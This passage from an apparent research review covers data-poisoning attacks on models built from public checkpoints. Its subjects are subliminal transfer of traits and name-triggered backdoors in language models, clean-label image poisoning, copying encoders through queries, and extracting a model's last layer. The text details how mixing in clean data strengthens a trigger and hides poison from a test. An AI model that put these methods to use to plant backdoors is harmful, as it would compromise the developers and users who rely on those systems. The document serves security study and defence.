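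R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the model predicts. A simple linear formula reaches an R² of 0.27, so the student learnt something beyond that formula. The backdoor student never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

Three of these four students learnt from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which ordinary text doesn't contain. The fourth learnt to count letters from 11,000 ordinary answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on text alone, the student's R² for the random network was zero, although it learnt to answer with four numbers. A backdoor still transferred from text alone, but it took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French replies peaked at 17%. The results for text alone are a better guide to what a data poisoner could achieve.

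The base model mattered here too. A Nemotron student trained on answers from the Qwen teacher that could count letters scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

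The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. This dependence might not hinder an attacker, because many developers use the same system prompt for training and deployment.

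The claim about LoRA has not held up. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, but the lowest ranks need a higher one. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post from July 2026, showed that tuning the rate for each rank removes the peak, and that full fine-tuning also transfers the trait if the student sees enough different examples. Feng and colleagues confirmed this in November. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found it in fully fine-tuned versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

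LoRA still makes the attack much easier. Feng and colleagues think this is because it restricts how the student can change, so the student tends to learn something simple, such as a general preference for cats, instead of memorising the lists. Other restrictions had the same effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named cats, but it did so about 80% of the time when a penalty kept its changes small. A developer who uses LoRA or such a penalty to stay close to a public checkpoint may therefore be more exposed to this kind of poison than one who retrains all the weights.

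An attacker with the weights can also make a stronger teacher. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the teacher got its preference from a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. Ten thousand lists from such teachers were enough to influence even fully fine-tuned students. Training the vector requires access to the model's internals, which a public checkpoint provides.

Many of these results depend on the setup. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used more examples and tuned their settings, and their Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. A victim that gathers text from many models may therefore have some protection.

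### Mixing in clean data

In most of these experiments, the attacker's teacher generated all of the student's training data. A real victim would probably mix it with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing can strengthen the poison when it contains a trigger, rather than weaken it as one would expect.

In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A second student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, so the poisoned lists made up about 5% of its data. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't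 produce this result, and twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4% German replies.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the student associate the German-speaking teacher with the name Michael rather than with the number task. The name and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so that data doesn't show which one is linked to the teacher, and training tends to favour the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the teacher's influence, which makes the name a better explanation for that influence.

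The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to work. Unrelated instructions weakened the effect, which also required a minimum number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. An attacker could also supply the contrasting clean examples, since the public model can write both kinds. A victim who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

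### Phantom Transfer: when the base doesn't matter

*Phantom Transfer*, from February 2026, changed the method and found strong effects across model families. Its teacher, Gemma-3-12B, was given a system prompt to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. It then gave short answers to ordinary instructions, such as explaining what an API is, instead of continuing number lists. The researchers removed answers that referred to the target, trained other models on 20,000 of the remaining answers, and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person or religion. Models trained on clean answers never named the target, and the table shows how often the others did.

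| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

When the target was Reagan, Llama and Qwen were far more susceptible than Gemma 4, which comes from the same developer as the teacher. If shared weights carried the signal, Llama and Qwen should have been nearly immune. The order was different for Catholicism, so the strength of the attack seems to depend on the combination of model and target.

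The most likely explanation is that the answers carried subtle semantic cues. A model with a pro-Reagan bias may choose slightly different words and examples even when it writes about something else. Other models have learnt similar associations from similar pretraining text, so they can acquire the bias from these cues even if their weights are different. Lists of numbers leave much less room for such cues.

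Several findings fit this explanation. Answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, transferred a liking for Catholicism more than 50% of the time, while answers to moderately open-ended ones did so less than 20% of the time. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 rows of the Catholicism data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by the attack's developers, reports that the phrase "forging ahead" recurred in the pro-Stalin data. Their earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, reports that training on pro-Stalin data can produce a love of Lenin instead. That mistake is easier to explain if the signal lies in the meaning of the text than if it depends on chance features of the model's weights.

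A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* described the effect as subtle generalisation, citing the link between gold and Catholicism, and distinguished it from subliminal learning that depends on a particular model. The developers aren't sure that meaning fully explains the effect. They also made datasets by steering the teacher towards a target. These texts praised the target openly but usually had less effect than the subtle ones.

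How much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's base model depends on whether the trait has everyday associations that ordinary prose can convey. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour a famous politician could use almost any capable model as the teacher, without knowing the victim's base. An attacker who wants to pass on an arbitrary skill or preference through number lists would do much better with a teacher made from the victim's base or a close relative of it.

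## Does a wider choice of public checkpoints protect victims?

An attacker who crafts poisons on the wrong encoder can lose most of the benefit of knowing any encoder, so variety ought to help victims. Different victims could build on different checkpoints, and a single victim could keep its choice secret, choose at random, or combine several encoders in one system. An attacker can respond to all of these defenses by crafting poisons that work on many encoders.

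### Spreading victims over many checkpoints

Take the success rates of Bullseye Polytope on small frozen encoders, about 85% with the exact weights and 10% without them. If the attacker crafts poisons on one checkpoint and a share q of victims use it, the average success rate is

0.85q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.75q

If half of all victims use one checkpoint, an attacker who guesses that checkpoint succeeds 47.5% of the time on average. If ten checkpoints are equally common, the success rate is 17.5%. Further variety adds little protection, since a hundred equally common checkpoints would only lower the rate to 10.75%.

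This assumes that the attacker knows which checkpoint is most popular, targets only that one, and gets the poisons into every victim's training set. It also assumes that all checkpoints are equally easy to attack and that a wrong guess always reduces the attack's success by the same amount. The last assumption overstates victims' protection, because a repackaged copy of CLIP has the same weights as the original and a lightly fine-tuned version has nearly the same ones.

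The attack's success rates with and without a matching checkpoint matter even more, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that poisoning results are very sensitive to the test setup. Nightshade's average success rates on image generators are 89% when the attacker's checkpoint matches the victim's and 81% when it doesn't. At those rates, if victims went from half of them using the attacker's checkpoint to being spread evenly across ten checkpoints, the average would fall only from 85% to about 82%.

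An attacker could also plant a separate batch of poisons for each checkpoint. Ten checkpoints with 25 poisons each would require 250 poisons, which is every training image in the poisoned class in the frozen-encoder benchmark. Splitting 25 poisons among ten checkpoints would leave two or three for each, probably too few to work well.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose ten marketplaces scrape the same poisoned photos and all use the checkpoint that the attacker studied. On average, 8.5 of them accept the knife. They also tend to fail together, because every output layer that fits the poisons' labels mislabels a target at the centre of the poisons. If all ten always get the same result, there is an 85% chance that they all accept the knife and a 15% chance that none does.

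If each marketplace uses a different checkpoint and the attacker studied one of them, an average of only 1.75 marketplaces accept the knife. But if their results are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 94% (1 − 0.15 × 0.9⁹). Variety makes it much harder to get the knife listed everywhere, but it doesn't stop a seller who needs only one marketplace.

Algorithmic monoculture is widespread reliance on the same system or components. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, and shows that a shared algorithm can make their decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one firm on its own. This can happen without an attack or any other shock.

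*Picking on the Same Person* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. The paper did not study poisoning, in which an attacker actively looks for a failure that many systems share.

### A secret or random choice

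A single firm can protect itself even if most others use the same checkpoint. Suppose the firm picks checkpoint i with probability p_i. The attacker's best strategy is to target the checkpoint the firm is most likely to pick, which succeeds with probability 0.10 + 0.75 max p_i. This is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. A firm that picks uniformly at random from ten checkpoints therefore faces a 17.5% risk, regardless of how many other firms use each one. Keeping the choice secret without randomizing it gives less protection, because an attacker can still guess the obvious choice.

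The firm may lose some accuracy unless all ten checkpoints suit its task about equally well. It also has to choose at random again each time it retrains, in case the seller has fingerprinted the current classifier, and then recompute the features of all its old photos. There seems to be no published test of random choice as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data, so the 17.5% is a calculated figure that hasn't been checked by experiment.

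### Crafting poisons on many encoders at once

An attacker doesn't have to bet on one checkpoint. With m surrogates φ₁, …, φ_m and k poisons, Bullseye Polytope minimises

(1/m) Σ_i ‖φ_i(t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(p_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(t)‖²

Giving each of the k poisons a weight of 1/k centres the target among them on every surrogate. Convex Polytope instead uses weights c_j⁽ⁱ⁾ chosen separately for each surrogate. The corresponding version of Feature Collision tries to give every poison the target's features on every surrogate, which is much harder.

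Suppose an attacker uses five CIFAR-10 photos and ten encoders with 512 features each. With Bullseye Polytope, the attacker has to match 5,120 numbers by adjusting all five photos together, which have 15,360 pixel values in total (5 × 32 × 32 × 3). With Feature Collision, the attacker has to match the same 5,120 numbers with each photo separately, and each photo has only 3,072 pixel values. This comparison is rough because the limit on pixel changes makes both tasks harder, but larger photos give the attacker many more values to adjust.

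*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tested this approach with 18 surrogates, made by training six architectures with three levels of dropout each. Each of the eight victims had a frozen encoder and an output layer trained on 500 images, five of them poisons. Six victims had the same architectures as surrogates but different weights, and the other two had architectures that the attacker hadn't used. Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more on most victims, while Feature Collision's success rate never exceeded half on any victim.

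Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with Bullseye Polytope, which took under an hour to craft five poisons, while Convex Polytope took about 17 GPU-hours. The table shows Bullseye Polytope's average success across the eight victims after a shorter run.

| Poisons among 500 images | Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 25 | 28% |
| 5 | about 25 | 42.5% |
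| 10 | about 25 | 57.75% |
| 25 | about 25 | about 75% |
| 5 | about 8 | 33% |
| 5 | about 3 | 4.5% |

These rates are mostly far above the benchmark's 10% for poisons crafted on a single surrogate. The larger pixel changes explain only part of the difference, since success was still 33% with changes at about the benchmark's limit. The share of poisons doesn't explain the rest, because it was 1% (five in 500), the same as in the benchmark.

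Other differences also favoured the attacker. All the encoders had learnt the victim's ten classes, whereas the benchmark's encoders were trained on a different dataset. The benchmark's victims had five times as many real images of the target's class, and such images are the main reason attacks fail. The choice of classes helped a little too. A version of the attack that averages over three random draws of dropout got a frog classified as a ship in 47.25% of attempts, but its success rate across all 90 pairs of classes was 40.83%.

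The number of surrogates probably explains much of the rest, though these experiments don't isolate its effect. Averaging over dropout, a stand-in for extra surrogates, raised attack success on the frog images from 42.5% to 47.25%.

If poisons crafted this way succeed 33% of the time on any encoder, they work better than poisons crafted for a single checkpoint whenever fewer than about 31% of victims use that checkpoint. With ten equally common checkpoints, the attacker would therefore switch to them and succeed 33% of the time instead of 17.5%. Variety would still help victims by lowering the attacker's success rate from 85% to about a third. The benefit could be greater if the attacker's surrogates shared no training images with the victim's encoder, a condition that reduced success to 20–25%.

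With public checkpoints, however, the attacker may do better than these figures suggest. The surrogates in these tests never included the victim's exact weights, but if the victim uses one of ten public encoders, the attacker can include them by downloading all ten and crafting poisons on them together. Neither paper measured how well this works. Success depends on how many encoders one small set of poisons can work against at once, so a longer list of candidates protects the victim only if it makes such poisons too hard to craft.

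### How different are separately trained encoders?

Poisons might also transfer because encoders resemble one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their features converge on a common representation of the world, whatever their architecture or training data. They gave 1,024 pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's features. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the image models.

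Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that an attacker can translate text features from one encoder to another without having features of the same text from both. They trained a network to map both sets of features into a shared space and back. Translation raised the average cosine similarity between features from two text encoders, GTR and Granite, from −0.03 to 0.81, and the correct match was then the closest of 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. The method was less reliable on medical records, where it matched only 1% of texts correctly for one pair of encoders.

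In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later disputed how much models converge. They found that larger models score as more similar partly because they have more features and layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. The correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the same items are neighbours across models, but the distances between them differ.

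*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree on the links that connect a whole dataset as well as on close neighbours, but again much less on distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) think the correction by Gröger and colleagues may itself have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the best-matching pair of layers, but they regard the question as open.

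*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image model and a language model agree less as the collection they are compared on grows. The share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. The drop matters less for a photo classifier, because agreement between models of the same kind of data stayed stable.

Suppose two image encoders had the same geometry, so that φ′(x) = Aφ(x) + b for every possible image x, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. Poisons would then transfer perfectly. This map preserves averages, so a target at the mean of the poisons on φ would also be at their mean on φ′. Poisons are not guaranteed to transfer this way between encoders that agree only about which images are neighbours.

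Researchers measure the similarity between encoders on ordinary images, not doctored ones. A small pixel change δ to an image x moves the features by about J(x)δ on one encoder and J′(x)δ on the other, where J and J′ are the encoders' Jacobians. Even if a linear map A converts the first encoder's features into the second's on every ordinary photo, J′(x)δ need not equal AJ(x)δ when δ is a change that never occurs in ordinary photos.

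Suppose images have two properties, x and y, and y is zero in every ordinary photo. One encoder computes x and another computes x + 100y, so they agree exactly on all ordinary photos. Raising y by 0.01 shifts the second encoder's output by 1 but leaves the first's unchanged, so a poison crafted on the second by raising y would not affect the first. Fingerprinting relies on such differences.

Convergence could even work against the seller. If another encoder represents spoons much as φ does, it will probably place the doctored spoon among the spoons, and the poison will fail. However, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* cites evidence that models trained on the same data share some weaknesses to small pixel changes, which would help explain why crafting poison on many surrogates works. Convergence should help an attacker most when the poison contains something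 that any good encoder detects, such as a faint overlay of the knife photo.

### Several encoders in one system

The marketplace firm could train a separate output layer on each of three encoders and take a majority vote. If the attacker crafted the poisons on one of the three and the results are independent, the knife gets at least two votes with probability 0.85 × 0.19 + 0.15 × 0.01, or 16.3%. If the poisons instead succeed 33% of the time on each encoder, the probability is about 25%. Requiring all three to agree before permitting a photo would lower these risks to about 1% and 4% but reject more harmless photos. The real risks are probably higher, because a target that is easy to attack on one encoder may be easy on the others too.

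Alternatively, the firm could join the three lists of features and train one output layer on all of them. If the attacker knows all three encoders, Bullseye Polytope still works, because a target at the mean of the poisons in each encoder's features is also at their mean in the joined list. Convex Polytope loses its guarantee, because it may use different weights for each encoder.

Now suppose the attacker has missed one encoder, ψ, but has centred the target on the others. Let v_m and v_i be the weights that the output layer gives to ψ's features for "permitted" and for another class i. The target's lead for "permitted" over class i is then

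(average lead of the poisons) + (v_m − v_i) · [ψ(t) − (1/k) Σ_j ψ(p_j)]

The attack fails if the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first for some class. The extra encoder therefore protects the firm only if the output layer relies on it enough.

No one seems to have published a test of either arrangement against poisoned fine-tuning data. The closest work is *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which deals with encoders that an attacker has already backdoored. The defender trains a network on clean images to judge whether the suspect encoder's features for an image fit those from trusted public encoders. If they don't, the image may contain a trigger, and a second version of the network can correct the features. With SigLIP2 and DINOv2 as the trusted encoders, this cut the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 99.18% to 3.43%.

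Chen, Dong and colleagues also used four references and let an attacker who knew about the defence corrupt some of them. The table shows how often the backdoor then succeeded.

| References corrupted | SigLIP2 among them | SigLIP2 not among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| One | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Two | 46.2–78.2% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Three | 67.9–96.0% | 3.9% |
| Four | 100% | – |

The defence depended far more on SigLIP2 than on the other three reference encoders. Corrupting SigLIP2 and one other encoder did much more damage than corrupting all three of the others. Four encoders can therefore give much less protection than expected from their number.

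This check also wouldn't catch the seller's knife photo. The photo is unaltered, so the encoders would all represent it correctly, and the fault would be in the output layer. To find the attack, the firm would have to compare encoders on its training photos, where one encoder represents the doctored spoon as a knife and another may represent it as a spoon.

*PoisonedEncoder* (2022) tested voting as a defense against poisoned pretraining data. The defender pretrained 100 encoders, each on 500 randomly chosen images, and took a majority vote of the classifiers built on them. This stopped the attack, and the vote provably can't change if there are few enough poisons, but accuracy fell substantially. The protection came from giving each encoder different data, whereas a firm that trains output layers for several public encoders on the same photos exposes every output layer to the same poisons.

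The firm could get a similar effect with a single frozen encoder by training many output layers on different random samples of its photos and combining their votes. If 1% of the photos are poisons, a sample of 50 contains none about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so most of the votes would come from layers trained only on clean photos. Training an output layer takes little compute, but 50 photos may be too few to make it accurate.

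Public encoders can also help a firm filter its data. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses them to look for suspicious relationships among image-text examples, and tests whether the choice of encoder matters. For three attacks, the filter found every poison with each of four alternative encoders, and the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged didn't change. For Shadowcast, it again found every poison, but wrongly flagged 49.9% of clean examples with OpenCLIP and 7.4% with SigLIP. A firm that chose its filter's encoder at random could therefore discard about half of its clean data.

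## Does private pretraining take the advantage away?

The marketplace firm could pretrain its own encoder or change a public one before using it. How much this hides from the seller depends on what the firm starts from.

Further pretraining of a public checkpoint hides the least from the attacker. The firm would train CLIP on millions more photos and then freeze it. Cursor did something similar with Kimi K2.5, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) lists other cases, such as BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model made by further training Google's Gemma 2. The attacker still has the starting weights θ₀ and lacks only the change Δ. Fine-tuning on the poison can specifically push the spoon's features away from the knife's. Further pretraining doesn't do this if the seller's spoon isn't in the extra data, so the two images separate only through the encoder's general drift.

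Distillation hides more from the attacker. The firm trains a new encoder from random weights to reproduce CLIP's features, so the attacker has CLIP but not the new encoder, and may not know its architecture. The two encoders will produce similar features for ordinary photos, because the new one is trained to match CLIP on them, but not necessarily for doctored photos.

If the firm trains from scratch on public data, the attacker can train encoders on the same data but can't reproduce the firm's encoder. Zingg and colleagues point out that two runs of the same training code on the same data give different weights, because large-scale training isn't deterministic. They found no notable language model with open data and closed weights, so this option seems rare for text. If the firm trains from scratch on private data, the attacker has to guess the data as well.

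The firm could also fine-tune a closed model through its provider's service. The attacker then can't see the weights or, usually, the architecture, but may be able to buy the same service, since thousands of customers can share one closed checkpoint. An attacker could upload trial poisons mixed with a stand-in for the victim's data and check whether the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker learns only whether the poisons worked and gets no gradient, so this suits handwritten text better than optimised pixels. Subliminal learning doesn't require the weights either, since an attacker can prompt a closed model to write number lists, and the effect even transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

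### Poisoning without the victim's pretraining data

The most direct evidence comes from tests of Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope on frozen encoders. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the attacker's surrogates on the same images as the victim's encoder, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% to 47.25% of the time.

In the limited-knowledge tests, the victims' encoders were trained on the first 2,400 images of each class and the surrogates on the next 2,400, so the two sets had no images in common. Success fell to 20–25%, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than Convex Polytope. When half of the surrogates' images were also in the victim's set, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by about 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on how many dropout draws it averaged over.

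*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports similar tests of Convex Polytope with 12 surrogates of four architectures. When the surrogates' and victims' training sets shared no images, the poisons still worked on some victims whose architecture the attacker hadn't used. The poisons transferred better to high-capacity networks such as DenseNet121 than to low-capacity ones such as MobileNetV2, probably because high-capacity networks fit their training data more closely.

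Hiding the pretraining data therefore roughly halved the attack's success. Part of the drop may have occurred because the encoders in the limited-knowledge tests learnt from half as many images. But both halves came from CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes and the same kind of photo. A firm that pretrained on its own product photos might get an encoder much less like the attacker's surrogates.

Hiding the weights may matter more than hiding the data. In the frozen-encoder benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's success fell from 85% to 10% when the attacker knew the architecture but not the weights. A firm might get much of that protection by training a standard architecture on public data with a new random seed. Private data would then help mainly against an attacker who crafts poisons on many surrogates at once.

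Training many surrogates takes little compute for CIFAR-10 but a lot for CLIP. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained one CLIP encoder for 432 hours on 592 GPUs, or about 256,000 GPU-hours. Eighteen surrogates of that size would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours. An attacker would more likely download public encoders that other groups trained on other data, and that situation is closer to the test with no images in common.

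Private pretraining gives little protection against poisons that need no weights, such as mislabelled text.

### Copying an encoder through queries

Some companies sell access to a private encoder. A customer sends an image and gets back its features. Liu, Jia and colleagues showed that a customer can use these answers to train a copy. The attacker collects unlabelled images, queries the real encoder φ once for each, and trains the copy φ̂ to minimise

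Σ ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² + λ Σ ‖φ(x) − φ̂(a(x))‖²

Here a(x) is a randomly altered version of the image x, for example flipped or converted to greyscale, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The attacker doesn't pay for the features of a(x) and instead assumes they are about the same as those of x.

Across four tasks, classifiers built on the copy of CLIP were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original. Making the copy took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one GPU. Copying a commercial encoder from the company Clarifai cost $16 in fees, while training and testing the four classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60.

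Providers can try to prevent copying by rounding the features, returning only the largest ones or adding noise. To get round these defences, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, trained classifiers that recognise which defence a provider uses, with over 99% accuracy, and generative networks that estimate the original features. This improved the accuracy of existing copying attacks by up to 24.63%.

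A copy that is good enough for classification may still be too inaccurate for crafting poisons. Write e(x) = φ(x) − φ̂(x) for the copy's error on an image x. Suppose the seller uses Bullseye Polytope and centres the knife photo t perfectly among k poisons on the copy. On the real encoder, the distance from the centre is then the length of

φ(t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ(p_j) = e(t) − (1/k) Σ_j e(p_j)

The knife photo is an ordinary image, so e(t) should be small. The errors e(p_j) may be large, because the copy never trained on doctored spoons. The second term of the loss might make these errors larger. It trains the copy to give altered images the same features as the originals, whereas a poison depends on small alterations that move the features a long way.

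An attacker who can keep querying the encoder can reduce these errors. The seller sends the doctored spoon images to the service, adds the true features the service returns to the copy's training data, and optimises the pixels again. Each round takes only a few queries. Nobody seems to have published a test of poisons crafted this way, so it isn't clear how many rounds the seller would need.

Researchers have tested stolen copies for a related purpose, altering inputs to fool a finished model. In *Can't Steal?* (2022), inputs altered on a stolen encoder lowered the target's accuracy to 20.3%, only about four points below the 24.6% achieved with a different, baseline model. *Army of Thieves* (2023) found that such inputs transferred poorly when the copy and the target had different architectures, even though the copy was accurate and usually agreed with the target. By contrast, *High Accuracy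 and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) recovered a network's function almost exactly, and every altered input then transferred. Poisons probably also require a copy that matches the original on unusual inputs, not just one that is equally accurate.

Copying takes many queries, so a provider may be able to notice it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues that each query can look harmless while the traffic as a whole looks suspicious. But the 2019 extraction paper warns that attackers who choose all their queries in advance can evade detectors that look for query patterns.

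This method works only on encoders that return features to outsiders. If the marketplace firm runs a private encoder inside its own classifier, the seller sees only the label, "knife" or "permitted", and can't use the method. A firm that rents its encoder from a provider is more exposed, because the seller can rent from the same provider.

### What queries reveal about a language model

Attackers can recover much less of a large language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of several commercial models. This layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g(p), by a matrix W to give a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

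scores = W g(p)

Since l is much larger than h, the scores for all prompts p lie in an h-dimensional subspace. The attacker puts the scores for more than h prompts in a matrix. The number of singular values clearly above zero is h. The same calculation also gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

For under $20, the attack recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and showed that their widths h were 1,024 and 2,048. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

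The last layer isn't enough to craft optimised poisons. The attacker would need g, which contains nearly all of the model, to calculate how a training example affects the weights. Earlier methods that recover whole networks don't work on language models, partly because these take tokens as input and contain components such as attention.

The layer could still help an attacker identify the base model. Multiplying W by an unknown invertible matrix doesn't change the subspace its columns span. If the developer started from a public model and left the last layer unchanged, as some uses of LoRA do, this subspace would match the public model's. The attacker could then download the public model and get almost everything the queries didn't reveal.

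### Leaks and hidden ancestry

If the weights leaked, the attacker would have the same knowledge as from a public checkpoint. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) mentions that an insider could release the model, or someone with a device that runs it could extract it from the software. A firm that keeps its encoder on its own servers avoids extraction from a device.

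A leaked database of features would reveal less. But an attacker could use the leaked features to train a translator like Jha and colleagues', attach it to a public encoder, and use the pair as a surrogate for the private encoder. This would probably work better for ordinary text than for text the attacker has optimised.

A supposedly private model can also be built on a public one without its users knowing. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) suspected this of a text encoder that Cohere sells for search. Cohere's public tokenizer used BERT's code, the encoder accepted at most 512 tokens, and it returned 1,024 features, as the large version of BERT does. OpenAI's encoder accepted 8,192 tokens and returned 3,072 features, so BERT was an unlikely base for it.

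Tamber and colleagues copied both encoders by training BERT on up to 8.7 million texts and their features, for less than $300. The table shows average search quality for the copies that started from BERT large. Scores are based on the first ten results, and 100 is perfect. In the middle column, the copy encodes the query and the original encodes the documents, so the search works only if their features are compatible.

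| Encoder | Original only | Copy for queries, original for documents | Copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

The copy of Cohere's encoder lost 0.9 points when it worked with the original, while the copy of OpenAI's lost 5.1. A common ancestor would explain the difference, though OpenAI's encoder may also be harder to copy because it returns three times as many features.

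If Cohere's encoder does come from BERT, an attacker has roughly its starting weights, though Cohere may have trained them much further. The attacker would then be in much the same position as with any fine-tuned public model, and could add the copy as a second surrogate.

### Are weights a design or a key?

The usual objection to relying on secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies this principle to machine learning and recommends testing defences against an attacker who knows the whole system. By that standard, a classifier isn't secure if it is safe only while its encoder is secret.

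A firm could argue that its weights are a secret key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows, and that the design is the architecture and training method, which it could publish. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires a legitimate secret to be easy for the defender to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to extract through queries. For example, a secret vector added to all of a model's outputs fails the second condition because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

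Weights pretrained from scratch are expensive to replace. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, retraining the CLIP encoder described above would cost about $256,000, whereas a computer can generate a new cipher key almost instantly. Distillation is far cheaper. The 54-hour copy of CLIP suggests that the firm could make a fresh encoder with a few days on one GPU, if it accepted an encoder that lost up to about 7% of the original's accuracy. The firm would also have to recompute its saved features and retrain its output layer.

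The new encoder would protect the firm only if poisons crafted on the old one stopped working. They mostly stopped working in the benchmark, where the encoders were trained separately, but nobody seems to have tested this for two encoders distilled from the same teacher. If they did stop working, the new encoder would protect the firm even from poisons the seller had already planted, whereas a new cipher key doesn't protect messages an enemy has already intercepted.

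Weights also do badly on the second condition if outsiders can obtain features. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares copying a network to attacking a cipher by choosing messages and observing how it encrypts them. Unlike ciphers, networks are designed to be accurate rather than to resist this kind of attack.

Some researchers have tried adding a smaller secret to a network. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a public algorithm with a secret key. The attacker may know the architecture and training data and may observe the outputs, but doesn't know the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the network, so that altered inputs made for one key don't work on a system with another. It suggests that a camera maker could give a separate key to each bank, though not to each cheap camera. Both papers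 deal with altered inputs, not poisoned training data.

To protect against the seller, such a key would have to change the image before the encoder receives it or change the encoder itself, and either could make the classifier less accurate. If the firm keeps the public encoder and multiplies its features by a secret matrix, the target's features stay at the mean of the poisons' features, so the key gives no protection against Bullseye Polytope.

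Secrecy can still be useful when it isn't the only defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks with altered inputs on 181 models. Attackers did better when their surrogate and the victim were either both defended or both undefended. They conclude that revealing even whether a model is defended can sometimes make a system less secure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defends Kerckhoffs's principle but says that it doesn't require disclosing every detail. The marketplace firm could reasonably keep its weights secret, as long as it also tests its other defences on the assumption that the seller has the weights.

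### The costs of going private

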